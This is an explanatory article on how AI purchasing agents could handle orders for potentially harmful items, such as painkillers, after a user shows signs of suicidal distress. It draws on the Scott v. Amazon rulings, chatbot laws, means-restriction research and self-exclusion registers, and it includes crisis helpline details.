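# AI purchasing agents and access to lethal means after signs of distress

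## What purchasing agents do and what restricting access to means involves

A purchasing agent is an AI system that can find, order and pay for goods for a user. An AI company or a retailer may run it, or the user may run it on their own computer. Means restriction, a much older idea, is the prevention of suicide by making a dangerous method harder to obtain or less dangerous. Familiar forms include barriers on bridges, locked storage and pack-size limits, which legally cap how much of a medicine one pack or one sale may contain. Means restriction becomes relevant to purchasing agents when a user shows signs of distress (statements or behaviour suggesting that they may be thinking of suicide or self-harm) and then asks an agent to buy something that could do harm.

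Anyone having suicidal thoughts can talk to someone now. In the United States and Canada, people can call or text 988 at any hour to reach a crisis service. In the United Kingdom and Ireland, they can call Samaritans on 116 123. Find A Helpline lists services in many other countries. If someone's life is in immediate danger, the number to call is the local emergency number.

### One order, from request to doorstep

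A hypothetical user, Ruth, tells the assistant on her phone one evening that she is worn out and cannot see things getting better. At lunchtime the next day, she asks it to order bread, coffee and an ordinary painkiller. She may have a headache, like most people who buy painkillers, or she may be in danger, and the assistant cannot tell which from the order alone.

Ruth's request goes first to the agent's provider. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that users can message Meta's agent Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and that it can then open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for them. With a general assistant like this, the same company receives both Ruth's signs of distress and her purchase request. Whether its agent connects them depends on how long the company keeps conversations and which ones the agent uses when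 it shops. The provider can also stop the sale at this point by having the agent ask a question or refuse.

Next the agent searches and picks a merchant. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) distinguishes two ways that agents buy from merchants. Some check out through a commerce protocol, a technical standard that gives the agent access to the merchant's checkout. Others use the merchant's web pages as a shopper would. Under a protocol, the merchant chooses which products to offer and the provider chooses which listings to accept, so either can remove a product before anyone asks for it. An agent using the merchant's web pages finds whatever any visitor finds. Each merchant sees its own orders, while the provider can see every merchant its agent visited for Ruth.

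The merchant first gets a clear view of the purchase when it receives the basket. Its software registers the product, the quantity and perhaps Ruth's earlier orders, and it can cap the number of packs or refuse the item. It has no record of Tuesday evening's conversation. When OpenAI launched its protocol in 2025, the design passed merchants only the details they needed for the order, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Launches Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Powered by Agentic Commerce Protocol*. This protects Ruth's privacy, but it also prevents the merchant from acting on anything she said in the conversation. Retailers' own assistants, such as Walmart's Sparky, differ because one company holds both the conversation and the basket. If Ruth runs the agent herself, there may be no company that sees both.

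The agent then waits for Ruth's approval. Muse needs a separate approval for each purchase, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026). OpenAI has announced a payment system that works in a similar way and goes first to US subscribers on its Pro plan (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). In ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa*, 2026). The scan is good evidence that Ruth herself wants the painkiller, but it doesn't show how she is feeling. A question about Tuesday evening could go in this existing pause without adding another. The pause may not last, because OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending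 limits, categories or time periods (Reuters, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases*, 2026).

After approval, the payment network supplies a token that stands in for the real card number, and the charge goes through. A payment firm can decline a charge instantly, and does so when it suspects fraud. But it usually sees only the merchant and the amount, so it can't tell that a grocery bill includes a painkiller.

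Delivery is the last step. Newsroom America noted that the merchant keeps control of fulfilment and returns, so it can normally cancel an order until the parcel leaves. The courier then carries a closed package to an address. Couriers who check identity for age-restricted goods meet the buyer and might notice signs of distress, but they don't know what is in the package or what happened the night before. Delivery helps mostly by adding hours or days between the order and its arrival.

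The provider of a general assistant is therefore often the only party that could connect the user's despair with the painkiller purchase. Merchants have more practice at refusing sales but much less information on which to base a refusal. It is also unsettled who must bear the consequences of an agent's purchase. In *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026), Courtney Robinson of the finance platform Akoya called liability "wide open" when an agent buys something the user did not intend.

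### How much agents buy, and which shops keep them out

Agents place very few orders for now. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that they placed about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday 2026, while far more people used AI to choose what to buy. A lack of trust seems to explain much of the gap. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them.

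Their caution has some basis. Wahba described a test in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or did not ask the obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with games, even though asking that is much easier than asking Ruth about Tuesday evening.

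Agent orders are still growing fast. Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, counted 197 times as many agent orders on its merchants' network in the days around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. The multiple is that large mostly because the 2025 figure was close to zero, and Forter's network covers only part of the market. Muse, which Meta launched in September, placed 53% of the agent orders in the week to November 29, ahead of xAI's Grok at 19% and ChatGPT at 18%. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for purchases that people made directly, and only about a quarter of agent orders were under $50. An agent order for a few groceries and a pack of painkillers is still unusual, but conversations like Ruth's on Tuesday may not be, since OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users a week.

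Some shops refuse agents altogether. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant in September, after asking Meta to remove the site from it, and cited security, privacy and transparency, as Bishop reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). Bishop described the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online stores, let Muse in, as Goswami noted in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026). By November, online retailers more generally were divided over agents, according to Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026). Amazon's stated reasons do not include self-harm. Such a block adds a little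 effort to buying any product, whether or not it is dangerous, because the customer has to place the order by hand.

### What the published rules cover

OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026), updated on September 29, bar merchants from listing prescription-only medicines, supplements, firearms and several other kinds of weapon, or dangerous chemicals and hazardous materials. The May version did not ban supplements or dangerous chemicals, but its stated scope was broader, covering anything that OpenAI's commerce features helped to sell. The stated scope is now product listings and merchant participation. OpenAI excludes certain trades, including debt relief, because payment networks commonly restrict them, so payment firms have some influence on the list. OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service* makes merchants responsible for compliance. The policies do not mention over-the-counter medicines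 or how much of any product a person may buy.

Google's rules on medicines are stricter. Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account* lists healthcare products and pharmaceuticals as ineligible for checkout through its Universal Commerce Protocol, along with weapons and goods that require an identity check for age. Merchants must mark each product as eligible, and any product left unmarked is treated as ineligible. They can also attach a safety warning that appears on the checkout screen. On a plain reading, these rules would exclude Ruth's painkiller regardless of who was buying it or what they had said the day before.

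OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbid people to use its services to promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm. This rule covers purchases, but it restricts users and gives no procedure for handling a lawful order from someone who was in despair the night before. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), a short guide to acceptable use, contains nothing on restricted purchases or self-harm.

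The closest existing link between signs of distress and purchasing is in advertising, where OpenAI already lets such signs change a commercial decision. Its *Ad policies* (2026) rules out adverts in conversations that involve a suicide or self-harm crisis, or significant mental health distress in a specific person. OpenAI weighs the content and context of the conversation, so a passing reference does not necessarily count. The policy would probably keep adverts out of Ruth's conversation on Tuesday, but OpenAI has published no rule about her order on Wednesday.

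Neither OpenAI's purchase rules nor Google's link what is being bought to the state of the person buying it. Neither company publishes a set of listed items, which are products that an agent's rules mark as needing special care because they can be used for self-harm. The agents may well behave more cautiously than the rules require, since companies also train their models to respond to distress. But a user, merchant or regulator could not tell from these rules in advance what would happen to Ruth's order.

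Product rules written for protocols also don't cover agents that order through a store's own pages. These agents placed 15% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the week of September 7, and 80% by the week of November 23, after Muse had arrived. Protection in those orders depends on the store's own safeguards and any the provider has built into the agent.

### Why obstacles can save lives

One reason to restrict access to lethal means is that suicidal crises are often short. The wish to die may rise and fall within hours or days. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, which suggests that keeping someone safe through a crisis often prevents a death rather than just delaying it.

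Methods also differ in how likely an attempt is to end in death. A person in crisis tends to use what is within reach, so the available methods affect who survives. The definition therefore covers making a method less dangerous as well as harder to obtain, because a person who still makes an attempt may survive it.

Friction is time, effort or human contact added to a purchase without forbidding it. It can help because, during the delay, the person's mood may lift, a friend may call or a pharmacist may ask a question. Shops usually try to reduce friction. Google tells merchants that its protocol checkout removes steps and may reduce cart abandonment, and the chief executive of Macy's, speaking about shopping agents in Wahba's article, asked "how do we make sure it doesn't add more friction?" That is the right aim for nearly every purchase, but for a very few, the best outcome available would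 be for the shopper to abandon the cart.

A restriction can fail in two ways. When it blocks one method, a person may switch to another, which is called method substitution, or get the means for the same method elsewhere, which is called displacement. Displacement occurs, for example, if Ruth is in danger, the agent declines her order, and she buys the painkiller from the corner shop on her way home.

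Method substitution and displacement bear on different decisions. Method substitution matters to whether a society should restrict a method at all, because a restriction would save nobody if everyone switched to something equally dangerous. Displacement matters to who should apply the restriction. Buyers have few other places to go if every seller applies a limit, but they can still use any shop if only one company's agent does. Both effects can be partial, so a restriction can save lives even though some people get round it. How many do so is a question of fact, as is the effect of pack-size limits on deaths, which researchers dispute.

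### What an agent could do with Ruth's order

Short of ignoring what she said, the agent has several responses open to it, and it can combine them.

- Complete the order. The painkiller arrives with the bread. This costs Ruth nothing if she has a headache and gives her no protection if she is in danger.
- Ask and offer help. The agent refers to what she said on Tuesday, asks how she is now and gives her a way to reach a crisis line. It may still place the order afterwards.
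- Cap the quantity. The agent buys one pack and no more, either for everybody or only after signs of distress.
- Delay. The agent holds the painkiller back for some hours or a day, sends the rest of the groceries, and asks her to confirm again later.
- Decline. The agent will not buy this item, though she remains free to buy it herself. It can give its reason or keep quiet about it, and a silent refusal may look like a fault in the software.
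- Involve another person. That could mean a pharmacist who talks to her before the sale, a trained member of the provider's staff, a relative or friend whom she named beforehand, or the emergency services.

These responses are only roughly in order of severity. A pharmacist's question may trouble Ruth less than a flat refusal, while a message to her sister could trouble her far more than either. The responses also require different amounts of knowledge about Ruth. A cap on all buyers requires none, but a delay based on what she said on Tuesday evening requires the agent to remember it, judge it correctly and use it in a setting where she may not have expected it to come up.

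There are three broad positions on how an agent should respond. The first is that after signs of distress it should temporarily cap, delay or decline orders for listed items, and offer help while it does so. The second is that it should ignore the conversation and apply the same limits to every buyer, along with any limits that users have set for themselves in advance. The third is that a lawful purchase is the buyer's own business, so the agent may offer help but should then complete the order.

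## The case for holding back risky purchases after signs of distress

Suppose Ruth had been plainer on Tuesday evening and told the assistant that she was thinking of ending her life. A cashier who sold her a painkiller the next day wouldn't know that and would do nothing wrong. Her assistant's provider would be in a different position, because she would be placing the order through the same software that received her message. People who want agents to cap, delay or decline purchases of listed items after signs of distress start from that difference.

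They argue that people are generally responsible for harm they could have foreseen and prevented by taking reasonable precautions. A harm can be foreseeable even when it is unlikely. Children rarely run into the road outside a school, but drivers slow down there, and most people would blame a driver who did not. After what Ruth said, a careful person would consider the danger of self-harm before sending her a listed item, even if a headache is still the more likely explanation.

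The agent also picks the product, pays for it and has it sent to Ruth's door, so the argument doesn't depend on a duty to rescue strangers, which many people doubt exists. If Ruth had confided in a neighbour instead and then asked him to fetch the painkiller from the shop, most people would expect him to ask how she was. They would think badly of him if he handed over the bag without a word, even though he is not a seller and the errand is lawful. Nobody can sensibly blame a program in the same way, so the responsibility falls on the company that decides what its agent does after such a conversation.

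The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in the harm they do. If the agent holds the painkiller back for a day and Ruth only had a headache, she is annoyed, and perhaps in pain until she gets to a shop. If it completes the order and she was in danger, she may die. Supporters of this view therefore ask for a temporary measure and think an agent can act without being sure. Taken alone, though, this reasoning would justify a pause on almost any suspicion, so supporters need some estimate of how often the suspicion is right. They also have to account for people who stop confiding in an assistant once they learn that what they say affects their shopping.

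### What the families alleged in Scott v. Amazon

The closest court case concerns an ordinary online shop, Amazon. Four people aged 17 to 27 died by suicide in 2020 and 2021 after buying a chemical product through its website. Their families sued in Washington State, and the state's Supreme Court ruled on February 19, 2026, that the claims could go ahead.

In *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, Justice Whitener (2026) described the families' allegation that the product, in the form Amazon sold it, had no legitimate household use. The families said bereaved parents had been warning Amazon since 2018 and that the company had received a letter from Congress. According to the complaints, Amazon kept selling the product without an age check, recommended other items that would help with a suicide, and emailed advertisements to people who had viewed it. It also allegedly deleted reviews in which grieving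 relatives warned other customers.

Amazon asked the courts to dismiss the case before anyone heard evidence. At that stage judges assume the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decide only whether the law could allow a claim. The trial court let the case continue, but the state's Court of Appeals sided with Amazon in 2024, as a federal judge had in 2023 in a similar suit, *McCarthy v. Amazon*. Both courts reasoned that a seller has no duty to warn of a known or obvious danger, according to the law firm Dechert. The Court of Appeals also relied on a much older rule about suicide.

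### Why the old rule on suicide did not protect Amazon

The rule came from a 1930 case. A taxi badly injured Harvey Arsnow, who died by suicide shortly after his lawsuit against the cab company ended in a mistrial. His widow sued the company and lost. The judges treated suicide as a superseding cause, meaning a new and independent act that breaks the causal link between one person's carelessness and another's harm. They made exceptions only for people whose injuries led them to act in delirium or frenzy, or on an uncontrollable impulse. The same court reaffirmed the rule in 1961.

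Amazon argued that the 1930 rule settled the matter because Washington's product liability act dates from 1981 and judges had to apply it using the negligence law of that time. The state Supreme Court disagreed because it had previously interpreted the act in light of later law. It added that the rule would not have decided the case anyway.

Whitener drew on a 1971 decision about a hospital patient's suicide attempt. People don't ordinarily associate suicide with careless driving, so it made some sense to treat Arsnow's death as a separate event. The hospital, by contrast, knew of its patient's risk before the alleged carelessness, and that knowledge gave it a duty to protect the patient. The families claimed that Amazon likewise knew of the danger before it made the sales. If they are right, suicide was the risk Amazon should have guarded against, and it would be strange to excuse the company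 because suicides followed.

The majority left the 1930 rule standing but held that it did not bar these claims. Justice Mungia agreed with the result but wanted to overturn the rule. He argued that people in unbearable pain who see no other way out are acting under duress, and that the law does not ordinarily treat such decisions as voluntary. The rule also came from a time when any fault by the victim defeated a claim, whereas since 1973 Washington has reduced damages in proportion to that fault. Justice Gordon McCloud accepted most of this but did not want to replace one blanket rule with another. She would have held that suicide is "not necessarily" a voluntary choice and left the question to a jury in each case.

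### What the American rulings leave open

Nobody has yet proved any of the allegations in *Scott*. The court confirmed that Amazon owed its customers reasonable care, but a jury would have to decide whether suicide was a foreseeable result of these sales, whether Amazon was careless and whether this contributed to the deaths. Amazon can still raise the buyers' misuse of the product as a defence.

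Amazon asked how often customers must misuse a product before a shop has to stop selling it, and warned that a single report might be enough to create liability. Whitener replied that this overstated a ruling that only allowed the case to proceed. That is true, but the threshold still needs to be set. Providers of purchasing agents would face the same problem with what a customer says. They would need to know whether Ruth's original remark, that she could not see things getting better, was enough to create a duty, or whether only the plainer statement imagined here would be.

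On March 12, 2026, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, followed *Scott* and revived the other suit, *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), which concerns two more deaths. The judges rejected Amazon's argument that a seller is liable only for a defective product. This matters for agents because Ruth's painkiller is not defective either. The judges left it to a jury to decide whether better warnings would have made a difference. A claim about deleted reviews stayed out of the case because the families did not challenge the lower court's finding that it was barred by a federal law protecting websites that host other people's content. The memorandum is not binding precedent, and the judges took no view on whether the remaining claims would succeed.

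Alabama's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion, ruling that families cannot sue over deaths by suicide when the defendant is a company that once sold the same kind of product, Daniel Fisher of Legal Newsline reported on December 3, 2026. Both courts can be right about their own state's law, because each state sets its own rules on negligence and product liability.

How much the Alabama result should reassure an agent's provider depends on the legal ground for it. A court might protect a seller because buyers misused the product, because suicide breaks the chain of causation, or because the seller had no reason to suspect a particular buyer. Either of the first two grounds could protect a provider even after Ruth's conversation, but the third could not. The outcome alone doesn't show which ground applied.

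### How an agent differs from the seller in Scott

The warnings that Amazon allegedly received were about a product and the sort of people who were buying it, not about these four customers. Reed Smith's *Scott If That Isn’t Superseding Cause Then We Don’t Know What Is*, a commentary by lawyers who defend manufacturers, emphasizes this point. It argues that the hospital in the 1971 case knew about a specific patient, while Amazon's customers were strangers on the internet, so the ruling seems to create a duty to the entire world.

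That objection would not help the provider of Ruth's assistant. The provider has information about one identifiable person before the sale, so its position is closer to the hospital's than Amazon's was. It does not have the hospital's medical staff or custody of Ruth, so it could hardly owe her the same level of care. But asking her a question and delaying the purchase by a day is far less than a hospital has to provide.

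Mungia's opinion discusses negligent entrustment, a legal doctrine that fits agents even better. Under this doctrine, people who supply an object may be liable if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way because of "youth, inexperience, or otherwise". In 1982 the Washington court applied it to a gun shop owner who had given a weapon and ammunition to a visibly drunk man, who left and immediately shot someone. Mungia saw no reason why a supplier had to observe the customer's vulnerability in person, so a typed conversation might also give a supplier reason to know about it.

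It is less clear whether an agent's provider supplies anything. The doctrine covers supply "through a third person", which could describe a company whose software has a merchant send a parcel. The provider would answer that its agent acts for Ruth and is more like her own hand than a shop. The provider might also fall outside Washington's product liability act, which governs sellers. It would then probably face the ordinary duty that the majority described, which requires everyone in Washington to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm from their own acts.

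The comparison with *Scott* is weakest on the type of product. The families in *Scott* said that the item had no household use, so an order for it was itself a warning. An agent would not need to have read anything about the buyer's state of mind to recognize the risk of such a product, and OpenAI's rules already keep dangerous chemicals out of merchants' listings. A rule based on signs of distress would mostly affect ordinary goods, such as the painkillers found in most homes, and the court's reasoning supports the rule much less for those goods.

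Reed Smith raised two further objections. The first is that a state cannot use lawsuits to ban medicines that federal regulators have approved. This objection is weaker against an agent that holds one order for a day, because shops can still sell the medicine. The second is that these buyers had researched and planned their deaths, and that only a ban would have stopped them. But the families alleged that all four sought help afterwards or otherwise tried to undo what they had done. If so, they might also have changed their minds during a delay. However, one of the four died weeks after delivery, and a pause of a day or two might not have prevented that death.

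### Whether a company can plead ignorance

Amazon argued that it had no way of knowing what these customers intended. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group, disputed this in a brief it filed as an outside party, *Electronic Privacy Information Center Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs-Petitioners* (2025). The brief lists what Amazon collects: searches, contacts, viewing habits, what people say to their smart speakers, every click on its site, and every time a cursor hovers over the add-to-basket button. Amazon uses this data to predict what people want and to recommend more of it. EPIC argues that Amazon cannot profit from this knowledge and then deny having it when a customer is in danger.

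EPIC also tried to show that Amazon can act when it chooses to. After the *Wall Street Journal* identified 4,152 listings for unsafe, banned or mislabelled products in 2019, Amazon removed or reworded more than 2,300 of them within hours. This is good evidence that Amazon can control its listings, but it is little evidence of what Amazon knows about its customers, because a company may hold thousands of data points about a customer without any person or program having concluded that she is suicidal. The majority in *Scott* did not need to resolve this, because it could point to the alleged warnings from parents and Congress.

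A purchasing agent closes much of that gap. Ruth has described her state of mind in a sentence, so nobody has to infer it from the movements of her cursor. OpenAI, for one, could not plausibly say that its systems are unable to recognise such a sentence, because its advertising policy already depends on recognising conversations of that kind.

The argument applies most directly to a retailer's own assistant, which uses the conversation to sell things. It applies less well to a subscription assistant, whose provider may earn nothing from the painkiller sale. It barely applies to a merchant who receives the order through a protocol and never sees the conversation.

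Tying duties to knowledge may lead companies to arrange to know less. A provider could delete conversations each night, or stop its shopping agent from reading them, which would strengthen its legal defence while leaving Ruth unprotected. The legal phrase "reason to know" partly addresses this, because it covers a company that keeps the conversations but avoids looking at them. It does not cover a company that has deleted them.

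That may be less of a flaw than it seems. EPIC's complaint was that Amazon used its surveillance "only for its own gain", and a privacy group would presumably be pleased if companies collected less. On this reading, a provider that uses past conversations to choose Ruth's coffee must also check them before it orders a listed item. A provider that keeps no record of them has no such duty, but it also gives up the personal recommendations that make an assistant profitable. Many companies would probably rather keep the data and accept the duty. If Ruth's provider chose not to, only a rule about the product that applied to every buyer would protect her.

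### What chatbot laws require

Legislators have begun to regulate what chatbots do when users mention suicide. California's Senate Bill 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), was signed on October 13, 2025, and took effect at the start of 2026. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* explains that operators of companion chatbots must maintain a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm, and to refer users to crisis services. If the law covers Ruth's assistant, its provider should have had a way to refer her to a crisis line on Tuesday evening. But the protocol covers only what the assistant tells her, so it would not apply to what the assistant buys for her on Wednesday.

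It is also unclear which assistants the law covers. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. A general assistant might well qualify. But the law excludes chatbots used solely for customer service, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), and this probably leaves out many retailers' shopping assistants.

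New York enacted a law on similar systems earlier in 2025. California's definition is slightly broader, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, because unlike New York's it does not refer to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or start conversations unprompted. Both definitions depend on how a system converses, and they do not differ on whether it can spend a user's money.

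California's law could still affect purchases indirectly. It allows people to sue if an operator injures them by breaking the law's rules. Completing an order is not in itself a breach, so a family would have to trace the harm to a missing or faulty protocol. From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and the office must publish data from those reports. A provider that has told the state how it recognises a user in Ruth's position would find it harder to persuade a jury that it could not have foreseen the danger when she placed her order.

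## The case for limits that apply to every buyer or are set by the buyer

If the agent treated every order for a listed item the same way, Ruth's provider would not need to connect Tuesday's conversation with Wednesday's order. The agent might refuse to buy certain products for any user, or buy no more than one pack for anybody. It might also follow a limit Ruth had set for herself months earlier, when she was well. Nobody would have to judge her state of mind, and she could tell the assistant how she felt without worrying that it would affect her shopping.

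People who favour such limits can still take Tuesday's message seriously. The assistant can respond that day with a question and a way to reach a crisis line. They object only to using the message to decide what she can buy the next day. *It's Hard To Predict Who Will Be Suicidal* (Pattani, 2026) reports that some mental health experts take a similar view of prevention in general, favouring protections that apply broadly and do not depend on an individual's risk.

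### Why a small effect on everyone can prevent more deaths

In the 1980s, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that the reasons one person falls ill may differ from the reasons one population has more illness than another. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* explains that he contrasted a high-risk strategy, which finds and protects the most susceptible people, with a population strategy, which tries to lower the risk for everyone.

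An invented example shows why the population strategy can prevent more deaths. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of ten million would die by suicide in a year. A screening system flags 100,000 people, and 200 of the deaths would occur among them. Their risk is one in 500, about 25 times everyone else's. Even so, a measure that prevents 30% of the deaths in that group saves 60 people, while one that prevents 10% of deaths in the whole population saves 100.

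Let *s* be the share of all deaths that would occur in the flagged group, *h* the proportion of those deaths that a targeted measure prevents, and *p* the proportion of all deaths that a general measure prevents. The general measure saves more people when *p* is greater than *s* × *h*. In the example, *s* × *h* is 0.2 × 0.3, so the general measure only has to prevent more than 6% of all deaths to save more people.

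The result depends heavily on *s*. If 70% of the people who would die had first told an assistant plainly that they were in danger, the general measure would have to prevent more than 21% of the deaths. Formal assessments by health services do not identify anywhere near 70%. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* reports that the vast majority of people who had a formal risk assessment before dying by suicide were rated "low risk". But people may tell an assistant things they would not tell a doctor, so an agent's figure could be higher.

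*A Markov chain model for studying suicide dynamics* applies Rose's reasoning to suicide in more detail. In the model, lowering a fairly small risk across a large population prevented more suicides than lowering the risk among people with mental illness. This would hold in practice only if the general reduction were at least as feasible as the targeted one, which is often hard to achieve.

Some policies seem to have small effects that add up. Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, describe a study of the minimum wage in all 50 states. Each extra dollar, after inflation, was associated with a 1.9% lower suicide rate. The study's researchers estimated that wage rises had prevented 8,000 suicides between 2006 and 2016, among people no one could have identified in advance.

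The people a general measure saves cannot know what saved them, and Rose saw that this makes such measures hard to win support for. He described a "prevention paradox", in which a measure can bring a large benefit to a population while offering very little to each person in it. In the invented example, the general measure saves one person in 100,000 and does nothing noticeable for the other 99,999, who may resent even a slight inconvenience.

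Limits on products, such as caps on painkillers, also work differently from a higher minimum wage, because they can only change what happens during a crisis and do not make anyone less unhappy. Their benefit is limited to deaths that involve the product, and it may be smaller still if people switch to another method.

### What happened when countries banned pesticides or licensed buyers

Pesticides are a useful comparison because some countries banned the most hazardous ones, while others let only certain workers buy them. Neither rule requires a seller to assess the buyer's mood. An assessment cited in Undark's *A New Strategy to Reduce Suicide by Pesticide Poisoning* (2021) attributed about 14 to 20% of suicides worldwide to pesticide poisoning. According to Undark, international agencies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), often with money from the pesticide industry, used to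 recommend mainly safe storage and sales restrictions. The WHO then began to support national bans.

*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 studies of pesticide restrictions in 15 countries. Pesticide suicides fell in 19 of them, more often after bans than after licensing.

Lim and colleagues could compare rates before and after a ban or licence in seven places, six of which had introduced bans. In five of those six, the pesticide suicide rate fell by between 31% (Bangladesh) and 58% (Germany). In the sixth, Crete, there were too few deaths to tell. The seventh place, Finland, introduced a licence in 1960 and had the largest fall, at 63%. Britain and Ireland introduced licences in the 1970s and afterwards recorded more deaths from the pesticide concerned, but the numbers were too small for a reliable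 comparison. The evidence against licensing therefore comes from very few places. The licences were introduced between 1960 and 1975 and the bans between 1984 and 2012, so other differences between the two periods may explain part of the difference in results.

More recent research strengthens the case for bans but provides little evidence about licences. *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (Rubbo, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found nine studies published since 2017, all from Asia and all reporting fewer pesticide suicides. In the six that adjusted for earlier trends, the fall ranged from 28% to 60.5%. Five studies also measured suicides by any method. Four of these found a fall, which was between 7% and 45.1% in the three that adjusted for earlier trends. Exceptions included a regional ban in the Indian state of Kerala, after which overall suicides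 rose by 3%.

In South Korea, pesticide suicides fell sharply in rural areas after a ban, while the trend in cities did not change. This is good evidence that the ban caused the fall, because a general improvement in the country's mental health should have changed the trend in cities too. However, Rubbo and colleagues judged only one of the nine studies to have a low risk of bias in every respect.

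Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, compared 20 reviews of different means restrictions and concluded that bans appear to be the most effective way to restrict pesticides. They rated 12 of the 20 reviews critically low in quality, but rated Rubbo and colleagues' review high. One of the weaker reviews covered measures that reduced access to pesticides without banning them. Only one of its five studies was large enough to be informative, and that study found no sign that self-poisoning had become less common.

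A likely reason for the difference is that a licence leaves the product on the farm, where the licence holder and the rest of the household can still reach it, while a ban eventually removes it from both shops and farms.

An agent that refuses to buy a listed item for any user cannot take the item off the market. Its refusal is closer to one retailer's decision to stop stocking the item, and buyers may still get it elsewhere. The pesticide studies therefore support a law covering all sellers much more strongly than one provider's policy. They also concern products that farmers could replace with less hazardous ones. Ruth's painkiller is useful to millions of households, so a cap on quantity is easier to defend than a ban.

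### How Britain and the United States control toxic chemicals

Britain combines a rule for all buyers with some judgment about individual sales. Under the Poisons Act 1972, as amended, members of the public need a licence to buy the most tightly controlled substances. They can buy a second group without a licence, but sellers must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, normally within 24 hours. Concern about explosives shaped much of the system, which also covers poisons.

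Unlike a ban, the reporting duty applies only when a seller has reasonable grounds for suspicion, so someone has to notice that an order does not fit any ordinary use. A report made after the sale does not keep the product from the buyer, as a refusal would, but it may allow the police to check on them. If purchasing agents place many of these orders, lawmakers will have to decide whether the agent's provider should share the duty. A provider that had to look for suspicious orders would be judging individuals again, which a limit on every buyer was meant to avoid.

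The US House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 that would have banned consumer sales of one toxic product that people were buying online. The Senate did not pass the bill, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that limits sales of the product to businesses that need it. This is closer to a pesticide licence than to a complete ban, and it places only a slight burden on ordinary buyers because few households have a use for the product.

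### Why a cap per sale is weaker when an agent does the buying

A cap on the quantity in one sale still lets people buy more, so it relies on the effort that each further purchase takes. If an agent makes those purchases, the buyer hardly notices the effort, and the cap will protect fewer people. Even if pack-size limits have saved lives in shops, the same limits may not work as well for orders placed through agents.

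The obvious remedy is to limit purchases per person over a period instead of per sale. American pharmacies already do this for a common decongestant that criminals can turn into an illegal drug. Buyers show identification, the pharmacy records the sale, and federal law sets daily and monthly limits for each person. In many states, pharmacies share an electronic record that cashiers use to check immediately whether a sale would exceed the limit. Sellers can therefore apply a personal limit without asking why anyone wants the medicine, although this system was not designed to prevent suicide.

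A provider could easily set up part of such a system, since it can already see what its agent buys for Ruth. It would need to record only the product type, quantity and date of each purchase, without using her conversations, and could delete each entry when the period ended.

But its count would cover only what its own agent bought. A limit across all agents and shops would require a common way to identify buyers and a shared record of their purchases, and someone would have to hold that record and be responsible for its security. The rules would also have to allow for a parent who shops for five people, or a carer who buys medicine for several clients, perhaps by letting a pharmacist approve a larger order. Even a cap per person that ignores how Ruth feels requires a history of her purchases, which a cap per sale does not.

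### Limits that people set for themselves

Ruth may know better than any provider which purchases would be dangerous for her, and when. Precommitment, which means limiting one's own later choices in advance, would let her act on that knowledge while she is well. McInnis, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Suicide prevention and mood disorders*, compare it to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that the Sirens' song could not lure him into wrecking his ship.

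*All Sales Final* (Armed with Reason, 2026) argues that people with depression should be able to add their own names to the database that American dealers check before selling a gun. Five states now have such registers: Washington, Utah, Virginia, Delaware and Colorado. According to the paper, a bill to create a national one is waiting for debate in the Senate.

The Code of Virginia's *Virginia Voluntary Do Not Sell Firearms List* (2020) lets any adult bar themselves from buying, possessing or transporting a firearm by sending the state police a form and a copy of their photo identification. They can ask to leave the list at any time, but the police must wait 21 days before removing them, and must then destroy the records. Employers, insurers, landlords and schools may not discriminate against people based on whether they are on the list.

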